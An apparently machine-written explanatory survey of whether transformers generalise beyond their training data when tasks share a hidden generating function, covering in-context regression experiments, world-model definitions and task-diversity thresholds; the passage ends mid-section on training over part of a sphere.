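# Whether language models generalise beyond their training data when the data share a hidden generating function

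## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on cases that its training data did not contain. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) illustrates an easier and a harder form with a translation system trained on United Nations documents. The easier test uses other United Nations documents and is in-distribution, meaning that the same process produced the training and test cases. The harder test uses requests from ordinary users, which have more colloquial phrasing and sentences of other lengths, and is out of distribution (OOD).

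The harder form of generalisation seems more achievable when a single rule produced all the data. For example, all correct sums follow the same addition procedure, and all taxi routes through a city follow the same street map. A language model that learned such a rule could be right about cases far from its training data, while a model that only fitted the examples might be right only about cases close to them. Nobody could tell the two models apart from their results on the training data.

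### Next-token prediction, training and prompts

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks in which each position of a sequence draws information from the positions before it. They operate on tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a transformer computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*:

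P(X₁, …, X_L) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(X_L | X₁, …, X_{L−1})

To generate text, software draws one token from the current distribution, appends it and repeats the step.

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, its internal numerical settings, so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller dataset, usually for a narrower purpose. In-context learning changes no weights. For example, a user writes a prompt with a few French words and their English translations, followed by one more French word, and the model translates it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, treat fine-tuning and in-context learning as two versions of one operation, in which the model receives a small dataset and becomes a function from inputs to outputs.

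Some notation makes "beyond the training data" more exact. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. Its support is the set of cases to which it gives more than zero probability. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, build each training example in two draws. They first draw a function f from a distribution over a function class F, a family of functions of the same form, such as all linear functions of 20 variables. Then they draw inputs x₁, x₂, … and write out the prompt

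x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, x_k, f(x_k), x_query

The model has to output f(x_query). One particular f is a task. It is also the latent generative function of its prompt, the rule that produced the data and that the data never state. (Usage varies: Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, call a whole function class a task.)

An input can be out of distribution without lying outside the support. Garg and colleagues draw their inputs from a bell curve, which gives some probability to every region of space, so a test made up of very large inputs has a different distribution but stays within the support. It is harder to tell whether a test goes beyond a commercial language model's training data, because outsiders rarely know what the training text contained. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training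 a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and testing it on stories with typos. Cen and colleagues define the support as only the sequences that occurred in training. Almost every real prompt lies outside the support by that definition, so the useful measure is the distance from the prompt to the nearest training sequence.

### Five tests that share a name

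Suppose that every task has the form y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Each task has its own vector w, which is separate from the network's weights. Let w have length one and point at an angle θ, so that w = (cos θ, sin θ), and let training use only angles from 0° to 90°. Both coordinates of every training input lie between −1 and 1, and each prompt contains at most ten solved examples before the query. Researchers could then run any of five tests and report the result as OOD generalisation.

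1. New inputs to a known function: keep θ at 30°, an angle from training, and ask for y at x = (5, 2). The right answer is 5.33.
2. A new function from the covered part of the class: set θ to 37.2°, an angle inside the arc that training happened to miss.
3. A function from the uncovered part: set θ to 200°.
4. A function outside the class: let y = x₁², which no choice of w can produce.
5. A longer input: keep the angles and inputs as they were, but give 40 solved examples.

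Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. Even with new inputs, it matters whether the solved examples shift along with the query or only the query shifts. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, call the first case covariate shift and the second query shift. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an experiment that kept the target function the same and widened only the range of the inputs. Transformers failed under shifts like this in settings where classical statistical estimators stay exact.

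The 37.2° test is the mildest, and it is often out-of-distribution (OOD) only in a loose sense. If the training angles were drawn from the whole arc, 37.2° is another draw from the same distribution. If training used a fixed list of angles, 37.2° is outside the support, but the list has nearby angles on both sides. Passing the test still shows that the model does more than recall a list.

The situation changes at θ = 200°, which is outside the training arc. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) study the same set-up in more dimensions, drawing training tasks from a cap of a sphere instead of an arc. They compare transformers with the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected error if tasks really do come from the training distribution. That predictor weights each candidate w by its prior probability times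 its fit to the examples. The prior is zero outside the arc, so a candidate there gets zero weight however well it fits. Given many slightly noisy examples from θ = 200°, the predictor therefore settles near the closest arrow in the arc, at 90°, and answers roughly y = x₂, while the true function is y = −0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂. A transformer perfectly adapted to the training distribution would fail this test in the same way. A transformer can pass, as some in the study did, only by departing from the Bayes-optimal predictor.

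Whether 200° is beyond the data also depends on the definition used. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation as prediction outside the support. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) mentions another definition, which counts only points outside the convex hull, the region formed by joining training points with straight lines. The vector (0.5, 0.6) is outside the support because it is too short to lie on the arc, but it is inside the hull. The arrow at 200° is outside both. Kwon and colleagues use the span, which contains every vector that can be made by adding multiples of the training vectors. Arrows at 0° and 90° span the whole plane, so 200° is inside the span. They prove that training on tasks from several separate subspaces is enough for a simplified one-layer transformer to generalise to tasks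 in the joint span, including tasks that had zero probability in training.

None of these measures helps for y = x₁², because the form of the rule has changed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found that a transformer in this position behaves like the model from its old function class that best fits the new examples. That fit is poor here because, over a square centred on zero, the closest function of the form w·x to x₁² is zero everywhere, while the true values average one third.

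Prompt length is a separate case, because a prompt longer than any in training has probability zero in the training distribution, whatever it contains. Thirty extra examples would help a person solve for w, but a transformer may have no learned way to handle the extra positions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, describe a transformer for taxi routes whose position codes (the numbers that mark a token's place in the sequence) are untrained beyond 99 moves.

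### Why a shared rule permits extrapolation without ensuring it

In the 200° task, x = (1, 0) gives −0.94 and x = (0, 1) gives −0.34. These two solved examples fix both unknowns, so w = (−0.94, −0.34), and the query (0.5, 1) has the answer −0.81. No step depends on the arc. Goddard and colleagues make the general point that when only w changes, the correct mapping from prompt to answer stays the same, but the distribution of prompts changes. A shared generating function makes extrapolation possible in the sense that a model that learned this mapping on a quarter of the circle could use it on the rest.

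A second procedure solves for w in the same way, then replaces the result with the nearest arrow on the training arc. It gives the same answers as the first on every noise-free training prompt, but on the 200° task it moves w to (0, 1) and answers 1 instead of −0.81. Training rewards correct answers on training prompts, so it cannot favour one procedure over the other.

Even with a single variable, two functions can fit the same data and differ outside its range. Suppose the data come from a kitchen scale, with true weights from 0 to 5 kilograms and readings that match them. The function f(x) = x fits these data. So does a function g that equals x up to 5 and stays at 5 above that, which describes a scale that sticks at its maximum. At 8 kilograms, f gives 8 and g gives 5. More readings between 0 and 5 kilograms would not help to choose between the functions, however many there were, because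 f and g are identical in that range.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit a given set of data. If a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the data give its value at m inputs, then exactly k^(n−m) functions fit. At any input outside the data, these functions split evenly among the k possible values. In their example, n = k = 19 and the data show that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three points. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives f(0) = 0, but f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits and gives f(0) = 9.

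Ebtekar and colleagues construct a family of 361 functions around the cubic that is as small as the family of straight lines, so small size is not a reason to prefer straight lines. Experience with earlier problems does not justify the preference either, because predicting the next function from past ones is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. The argument rules out a justification from data alone, but it does not imply that good guesses are rare in practice, since functions in the world are not drawn uniformly from all possibilities.

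The choice therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) describes this bias in simple networks that differed in the function each neuron applies to its input. Outside the training interval, networks with ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise) continued in a straight line, while networks with S-shaped tanh neurons levelled off. On the kitchen scale, the first bias would favour f and the second g, and which is better depends on the scale.

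A model with a suitable bias may still need the right training data to generalise. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised two-layer ReLU network recovers a linear function everywhere if its training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error outside the training range was much larger when the inputs covered only some directions. These are plain feedforward networks, and the proof does not carry over directly to transformers. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that transformers and language models also favour simple functions, and that this bias suits real data on average, so there may be cases where it does not.

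Next-token prediction has the same gap, as Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position*. They trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules. The first is that the counts match, and the second is that no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in training, and the model's continuation of it has no effect on the loss, the error score that training minimises. The model could still follow the first rule by evening up the counts, for instance by adding two b's. On eight-letter prompts of this kind, it did so 43.7% of the time. Two other transformers, one with extra training on helpful data and one on poisoned data, reached the same test loss but followed the first rule at very different rates. A low test loss is therefore weak evidence about how a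 model will continue prompts that have probability zero in training.

### Two senses of "world model"

Discussions of whether a model has found the hidden rule often depend on what "world model" means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the term in the literature, one that stresses prediction and one that stresses understanding through stable internal representations. For language models, these correspond to a weak and a strong sense of the term.

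In the weak sense, a model has a world model if it predicts its environment well. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a strict definition for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model recovers such a world if it can produce every sequence of moves the rules allow and no others. A model can fail this test even if almost all the moves it proposes are legal. In the paper's example, a variant of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A predictor that gives each column a probability of one seventh, regardless of the game so far, contains no information about the board. With columns 1,000 discs high, it still proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

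In the strong sense, a model has a world model if it internally represents the states and rules of its environment and uses those representations to predict or act. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, show why accurate prediction is not enough with the example of a lookup table that lists the next board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe. The table predicts perfectly, yet few people would say that it models the game. They require that some simple function, typically a linear probe (a linear predictor fitted to the network's internal activations), can recover the state of the world. They also require that no equally simple function of the raw input can do so, since otherwise the network has learned nothing that was not plain in the data. Their criteria cover states and leave the effects of actions to later work. Beckmann and colleagues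 require that the model's internal structure match the structure of the environment and that the model use it. They test the second requirement by altering the representation and checking whether behaviour changes accordingly.

The two senses support different expectations about new cases. A lookup table can predict well on the training distribution, but it gives no prediction for a sequence it does not contain. Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that a transformer could predict planetary orbits accurately and still fail to extrapolate according to Newtonian mechanics when adapted to a related task. A representation of states and rules gives more reason to expect success on new cases, just as a street map also covers routes that nobody has driven, but it does not guarantee correct behaviour. The two senses can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Vafa and colleagues concluded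 in 2024, from the outputs of a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes, that it was far from recovering the street map, but Beckmann and colleagues later found an accurate map in its activations.

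## Learning an unseen function from examples in the prompt

Researchers can most easily judge whether a transformer has learned a general rule when they chose the rule themselves and can compute the right answer to every query. In 2022, Garg and colleagues built such a test from sequences of numbers. Small transformers trained on similar sequences have since become a standard tool for studying in-context learning.

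### Prompts made of numbers

The training data consisted only of prompts in the form set out earlier, with no text. Each prompt had up to 41 inputs and used a new linear function y = w·x, where w has 20 coordinates. The inputs and the coordinates of w came from a bell curve centred on zero. The transformer received the numbers in each prompt directly, not as tokens. It had 12 layers and 9.5 million adjustable weights, far fewer weights than a commercial language model.

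The model predicted an output at every input in the sequence, so one long prompt gave it practice with no solved examples, with one, with two and so on up to 40. Training minimised the squared error averaged over these positions:

loss = average over i of [M(x₁, y₁, …, x_i, y_i, x_{i+1}) − y_{i+1}]²

Here M stands for the model's prediction. With 64 new prompts at each of 500,000 training steps, the model met 32 million different functions.

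The model could not have done well just by recalling a similar function from training. Errors are scaled so that always answering zero scores 1. On a new function, the best match among the 32 million training vectors would still give an error of about 0.2, while the trained model's error was 0.0006 with 40 solved examples in the prompt.

The baseline is least squares, which picks the weight vector with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With exact data and 20 unknowns, least squares makes no error once it has 20 examples, when the transformer's error was still 0.02. With fewer than 20 examples, too few to determine w, the two performed about equally well.

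Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on three other function classes, using a different method for comparison in each case. The first class was sparse linear functions, in which only three of the 20 coefficients are nonzero. They compared this transformer with Lasso, a version of least squares with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. The second class was decision trees that check the signs of four coordinates in turn and then look up an output. The third was small neural networks with 100 hidden neurons, for which they compared the transformer with a network of the same shape trained on the examples in the prompt.

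| Function class | Solved examples | Transformer's error | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, a standard tree-fitting method) |
| Small neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (trained network) |

The large margin on decision trees should be interpreted with some care, because XGBoost is a general-purpose method, while the transformer had trained on many trees drawn from the same distribution as the test trees. When the researchers gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, which are all these trees use, its error fell to 0.31, but the transformer's error was still much lower.

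All these tests drew prompts from the training distribution. The researchers then changed the prompts of the linear model without retraining it. In one test, all the solved examples shared one pattern of plus and minus signs across their coordinates, and the query usually had a different pattern. With 40 examples, the error rose only to 0.004, which rules out a method that averages the nearest examples. Restricting all inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace did not make the model less accurate. When inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the model did about as well as least squares with up to ten examples, but stopped improving after that.

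Changes of size increased the error most, especially when they affected the inputs. Tripling the inputs raised the error to 0.58, while tripling the weight vector raised it to 0.028. The researchers concluded that the model had learned linear regression with some generality.

### A regression worked by hand

Two coordinates are enough to show what the model has to compute. Suppose the hidden weight vector is w = (3, −1), and the prompt gives two solved examples and a query:

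x₁ = (1, 2), y₁ = 1
x₂ = (2, 1), y₂ = 5
x_query = (1, −1)

After the first example, infinitely many weight vectors fit. Because the training weights came from a bell curve centred on zero, the Bayes-optimal predictor uses the shortest vector that fits, (0.2, 0.4), and answers −0.2. After the second example, only one vector fits. Least squares finds it by first adding up products of the inputs with themselves and with the outputs:

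A = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ = [5 4; 4 5]
b = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ = (11, 7)

It then solves A w = b, which stands for two equations:

5w₁ + 4w₂ = 11
4w₁ + 5w₂ = 7

The solution is w = (3, −1), and the answer to the query is 3×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 4.

Solving the equations requires division, while a transformer's layers mostly multiply and add. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) shows that a simplified transformer can still be constructed to compute the exact least-squares solution to a simple regression task.

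Gradient descent reaches the same solution without division. It starts from w = (0, 0) and repeatedly shifts w so as to reduce the errors on the examples:

w ← w + η × Σ (y_i − w·x_i) x_i

The step size η is a small fixed number. With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = (1.1, 0.7) and an answer of 0.4. The second step gives w = (1.37, 0.61) and an answer of 0.76. It takes 44 steps to come within one per cent of the right answer.

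A single step from zero has a form that suits a transformer. The answer after that step is

η × [y₁(x₁·x_query) + y₂(x₂·x_query)] = 0.1 × [1×(−1) + 5×1] = 0.4

An attention layer computes sums of this kind. It scores how well each earlier position matches the current one, here x_i·x_query, and adds up the contents of those positions, here y_i, weighted by the scores. Standard attention first converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Linear attention, a simplified version, skips this conversion, so one layer can carry out the step exactly.

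### The proposal that the network runs a learning algorithm

The match between attention and gradient descent suggested an explanation for the 2022 results: training might have put a learning algorithm into the network's weights, and each pass through the network ran that algorithm on the examples in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues set out this hypothesis in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*. They proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). They also found that the predictions of trained transformers closely matched those of standard methods, and that the best match depended on the depth of the network and the noise in the data. Inside the networks, they found preliminary evidence for the hypothesis, as late layers encoded the weight vector and sums of products like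 A and b above.

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer with linear attention, trained on linear regression, learns to perform one step of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) proves that no single layer of this type can do better. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that larger transformers can approximate ridge regression and least squares as closely as desired. The number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically to come close to the best possible accuracy on linear problems.

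Most of these proofs concern what a transformer could compute with hand-chosen weights, which training may not find. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) makes this objection and adds that the theory often covers simplified architectures, so it is unclear whether the conclusions hold for standard transformers trained end to end. The limited precision of trained models gives some reason for doubt. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the error of transformers on least squares stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. The models even had trouble learning to multiply two lists of numbers element by element with high precision.

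The hypothesis was also narrower than it sounded. In their abstract, von Oswald and colleagues claim to explain the mechanism only for regression problems. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* complains that a quick reading of the abstract suggests an explanation of how GPT models learn from a few examples.

### What happens when the prompts shift

Least squares works for inputs of any size and in any direction, so a transformer that runs least squares should too. Prompts from outside the training distribution are therefore a better test of whether a transformer runs least squares than more prompts from within it.

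Even a network that does run gradient descent can fail such a test, because its step size is fixed in its weights. If training inputs come from a standard normal distribution and each prompt has n examples, a single step with η = 1/n gives the estimate (1/n) Σ y_i x_i, which is close to w when n is large. Tripling the inputs of the solved examples, but not the query, also triples their outputs, so the estimate becomes about 9w and the prediction is nine times too large. If w triples instead, the estimate triples with it and the prediction is right. Changing the query also causes no error, because the estimate of w does not depend on it.

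*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) showed a similar pattern in a trained one-layer network with linear attention. The network still worked when outputs were not exactly linear in the inputs or when queries came from a different distribution, but it failed when the inputs of the solved examples came from a different distribution. Training on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix this, which is expected if a single fixed step size has to serve all of them. The 12-layer model of Garg and colleagues had a milder form of the same weakness when inputs were rescaled. Such a failure is evidence against a general-purpose algorithm in the network but compatible with an algorithm tuned to the training inputs.

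Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested a more demanding shift in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They kept the 20 dimensions and 40 examples of the original set-up but confined all training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. The trained transformer did well on new prompts from that subspace, but its error rose sharply on prompts from the remaining 10 dimensions, and it also failed on prompts that used all 20. Least squares solved every version once it had enough examples. Confining the weight vectors instead of the inputs gave very similar results.

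This result is compatible with the earlier finding that restricting test inputs to a 10-dimensional subspace did no harm. Garg and colleagues trained the model on the full space and tested it on part of that space, so training had covered the directions in the test inputs. Hill and colleagues trained on part of the space and tested outside it. No training input had any component in the new directions, so training gave the network no information about how to process them. Least squares doesn't require such training because it treats all directions alike by construction.

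The unfamiliar part of each input probably disturbed the transformer's calculation. Hill and colleagues tested whether the transformer instead ignored that part and ran least squares on the rest. They gave least squares only the familiar part, and its errors differed from the transformer's.

On familiar prompts, most of the variation in the network's activations just before the final output lay along two fixed directions, and the prediction depended almost entirely on those two. On prompts from the new dimensions, the main directions changed from prompt to prompt. A simple statistical test based on the two fixed directions accepted 94% of familiar prompts and 19% of unfamiliar ones. For a transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, it accepted over 90% of both. The pattern of activations therefore depended on what the network had trained on, and it also predicted the size of the error.

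Even without any shift, Hill and colleagues' transformers were several orders of magnitude less accurate than least squares once the prompt had more than 20 examples. This alone is weak evidence about the method the network uses, since a rough implementation of the right algorithm would also be imprecise. The failures in new directions are stronger evidence, because greater numerical precision would not fix them.

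Coefficients larger than those in training cause errors even when training covered every direction. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* describes transformers trained on polynomials of one variable with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested on wider ranges. For straight lines, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 on the original range to 0.04 at twice the range, 0.62 at three times and 27 at ten times. Always answering zero would give an error of about 44 at ten times the range. Least squares remained exact at every range.

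The architecture is part of the cause, because a standard transformer rescales its final activations to a fixed size before the output, which limits how large its predictions can be. But a model trained without that rescaling did no better, with an error of 36 at ten times the training range. Attention may also be a cause. When the query was far outside its training range, attention in the first layer concentrated on the equivalent of about two positions, so most of the examples had little influence. Spreading the attention out did not restore accuracy, even in models trained that way from the start.

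It is unclear why the 2022 model did so much better with a tripled weight vector, but its training data may be one reason. That data was drawn from a bell curve, which has no hard limit, so it occasionally included outputs as large as those in the test. The polynomial models were trained on coefficients with a hard limit, and the straight-line outputs in their training data never exceeded 2 in size.

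In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a survey of whether language models can replace specialised ones, Rezaee (2026) cites Hill and colleagues as evidence against the algorithm hypothesis and considers their results consistent with memorisation. If memorisation here means recalling training functions, this reading goes too far, because the comparison with the 32 million training vectors rules that out for the original model. The evidence best fits an intermediate description, in which a transformer can compute a good estimate for a function absent from its training data but still depends on inputs of a familiar type. Rezaee's claim that the theory is unsettled even for the function classes where in-context learning succeeds is better supported.

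### Choosing between function classes

Language models train on many kinds of task, so it also matters what happens when a transformer trains on several function classes at once. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They used the same 9.5-million-parameter architecture and, for most tests, the same 20-dimensional inputs, but trained for longer, on about a billion prompts.

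One model was trained on an even mixture of dense linear functions, in which all 20 coefficients matter, and sparse ones, in which only two are nonzero. The two classes require different methods. Sixteen examples are usually enough to find a sparse function's two nonzero coefficients and their values, but too few to determine all 20 coefficients of a dense function. Although the prompts did not state which class a function came from, the mixed model performed about as well on each class as a model trained on that class alone, and those specialised models were close to optimal. Having to identify the class therefore reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Models trained on only one class did poorly on the other.

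On functions with about four active coefficients, a number that neither class contained, the mixed model's predictions fell between those of the two specialised models, which suggested that it might be able to blend what it had learned. To test this on classes that differ more, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on functions of one variable, some straight lines and some sine waves. It fitted new lines and new waves well. When they gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated, but erratic and unrelated to the examples if both contributed substantially. Such sums had probability zero in training, so the loss did not constrain the model's predictions for them.

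The model also coped with waves of fairly uncommon frequency, but its predictions broke down as the frequencies became extremely rare. Training frequencies averaged 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Such functions were within the support of the training distribution, but evidently too improbable for the model to learn to predict them.

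Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may owe more to the coverage of the training data than to an inductive bias that generalises by itself. The paper's closing discussion is more cautious than some readers, who have taken the results as evidence of a limit on AI. The researchers tried to build a version closer to a language model by sorting the numbers into buckets and treating each bucket as a token, but its loss barely fell during training. They also pointed out that in natural language it is much less clear what a function class is, or what a weighted sum of two tasks would be. Their results therefore apply directly only to models that read and output raw numbers.

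### One trained combination changes the others

That training mixture contained no weighted sums, so the experiment could not show whether transformers are bad at sums in general or had simply not been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training two transformers on four classes of basic function, the multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The first was also trained on multiples of sin 3x, so that both had five classes. The second was also trained on weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x, the only type of combination in its training data. The table gives the average squared errors after 31 to 40 solved examples.

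| Test functions | Trained on single functions only | Trained on one type of sum as well |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions (average) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| sin x with sin 2x | 0.039 | 0.0001 |
| sin x with cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| cos x with sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| cos x with cos 2x | 0.008 | 0.0009 |
| sin x with cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| All four | 0.184 | 0.0007 |

The second model had seen only one of these combinations in training, the sum of sin x and sin 2x. It still did far better than the first model on nearly all the others, including sums of all four functions, where its error was about 260 times smaller. The exception was sin x with cos x, on which both models did well. A sum of those two is another wave of the same frequency, shifted sideways, so fitting it may not have required much ability to combine functions.

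Products were harder, but including one type of product in training still brought most of the improvement. For the product of all four functions, the error fell from 0.051 with no products in training to 0.010 with one type and 0.007 with four.

Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as strong generalisation within a type of problem and none across types, with sums as one type and single functions as another. The claim of no generalisation across types is slightly overstated. On sums of cos x and cos 2x, for example, the first model's error was less than a tenth of that from random guessing, though still far too large to count as a solution. On sums of all four functions, its error was more than half that of random guessing.

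The researchers repeated the exercise with LLaMA-3, a pretrained language model, and it had the same difficulty generalising from single functions to combinations. Pretraining on text had therefore not taught it this skill. In more practical experiments on translation and calling software tools, mixing combined tasks into the training data improved in-context learning on tasks absent from those data. It sometimes also helped with simple tasks that the data did contain.

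This suggests that the earlier line-and-wave result was at least partly due to the lack of sums in the training data. Only one pattern of combination had to be added. Adding another class of single functions, sin 3x, did not have the same effect, so the type of function added mattered, not just the number.

### Shared features and separate coefficients

*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact theoretical account of what tasks can have in common. It divides in-context learning into two stages. Early attention layers turn each input into a list of features that serve every task. A final layer of linear attention then estimates how much each feature counts in the current task.

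For polynomials of degree d, the features are the powers of x:

v(x) = (1, x, x², …, x^d)

Each polynomial is a weighted sum of these features, so y = a·v(x) for some list of coefficients a. All polynomials of that degree use the same features, but the coefficients differ from task to task. Although y is a curved function of x, it is linear in v(x), so the regression worked by hand above applies with v(x) in place of x.

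Hsu and colleagues construct attention layers that compute the powers without error. The last layer then predicts

[(1/n) Σ y_i v(x_i)]ᵀ Σ_train⁻¹ v(x_query)

The bracket is an average over the n solved examples and contains all the information about the particular function. The matrix Σ_train, the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the training inputs, corrects for differences in how much the features vary and for correlations between them. As the number of examples grows, the prediction approaches that of the best-fitting polynomial. The construction also works for splines, curves made of polynomial pieces. The theory bounds the error in terms of the number of examples per prompt and the number of training prompts, with an extra term for functions that no polynomial of the chosen degree matches exactly.

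Earlier theory had mostly treated linear functions, where the inputs can serve as the features. The newer account explains how a network could handle a curve it has never seen, because only the curve's coefficients are new. It also suggests an explanation for the experiment with sines and cosines. A network that had all four basic functions as features, and fitted four coefficients at once, could produce any weighted sum of them. The transformer trained on single functions may have had suitable features but could fit coefficients only when one feature was active. If so, training on one type of sum would have corrected the fitting for the other sums as well. This is a conjecture, because Hsu and colleagues constructed their network by hand and did not analyse that transformer.

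The theory's error bounds assume that training and test prompts come from the same distribution and that all inputs lie in a bounded interval, so they do not guarantee success on shifted prompts. The matrix Σ_train⁻¹ is part of the network's weights, like the step size in the linear case. If the inputs of the solved examples come from a different distribution, the matrix no longer matches them, and the estimated coefficients can be wrong even though the features are correct.

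## How varied the training functions must be

A set of training functions can be varied because it contains many functions or because it covers much of the space of possible functions. Garg and colleagues drew a new function from the whole space for every prompt, so their training data had a lot of both kinds of variety. Later researchers reduced one kind at a time to find out how much a transformer needs to handle functions absent from its training data.

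### A fixed list of functions

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, limited the number of training functions. They drew a fixed list of M weight vectors from an eight-dimensional bell curve and built every training prompt from a vector on the list, with new inputs and noise each time. A prompt had up to 16 examples, and the output noise had variance σ² = 0.25. For the test, they drew new weight vectors from the same bell curve. Like the 37.2° task described earlier, these vectors are only mildly new.

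The best way to predict depends on which tasks can occur. If only the M listed vectors can occur, the Bayes-optimal predictor estimates the weight vector as a weighted average of the list:

ŵ = Σ p_i w⁽ⁱ⁾, with p_i = exp(−E_i / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−E_j / 2σ²)

Here E_i is the total squared error of the vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ on the examples so far. Raventós and colleagues call this predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. If any vector from the bell curve can occur, the best predictor is ridge regression:

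ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs of the solved examples, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The list does not appear in this formula.

For example, suppose there is one input variable, the list contains only w = 1 and w = −1, and the true function is y = 0.5x. The prompt gives the outputs 0.5 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 2. The total squared error is 1.25 for w = 1 and 11.25 for w = −1, so dMMSE puts almost all its weight on w = 1 and predicts 2 for a query at x = 2. Ridge regression computes ŵ = 2.5/5.25 ≈ 0.48 and predicts about 0.95, close to the correct value of 1. More examples would bring the ridge prediction closer to 1, but dMMSE would still predict 2.

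With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like dMMSE: it was close to optimal on listed functions and poor on new ones. With longer lists, it performed more like ridge regression. dMMSE also approaches ridge regression as the list fills the space, but the transformer got there with far fewer functions. Raventós and colleagues also tested functions halfway between two listed ones. On these, the transformer did no better than dMMSE with 32 listed functions, did better with 1,024, and matched ridge regression with 32,768.

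To find a threshold, the researchers varied the amount of training on each list. With lists of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) functions, more training made the model more like dMMSE, as one would expect, since that predictor has the lowest possible training loss. But with 2¹⁵ (32,768) functions or more, the model became more like ridge regression the longer it trained or the larger its batches were. The threshold therefore lies between these two numbers, and it was the same for both ways of adding training.

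Above the threshold, the transformer solved new tasks, but its training loss was slightly higher than it could have been. Imprecise memory of the training tasks does not fully explain this. The researchers replaced each listed vector in dMMSE with a small cloud of nearby vectors and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better on them.

The threshold for linear regression varies with the number of dimensions and with how the network is built and trained. It rose to roughly 2¹⁵ functions in 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ in 32. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of functions needed to fill the space, which is exponential in the dimension. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Stronger weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero during training, also lowered the threshold but made predictions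 less accurate.

### Training on part of a sphere

The vectors in that experiment came from the whole space, but Goddard and colleagues limited training to part of it. Their weight vectors had ten dimensions and length one, so each was a point on a sphere. They trained only on vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction. These vectors form a cap with half-angle φ, which becomes the whole sphere at φ = 180°. Each prompt had 50 examples and used a new vector from the cap.

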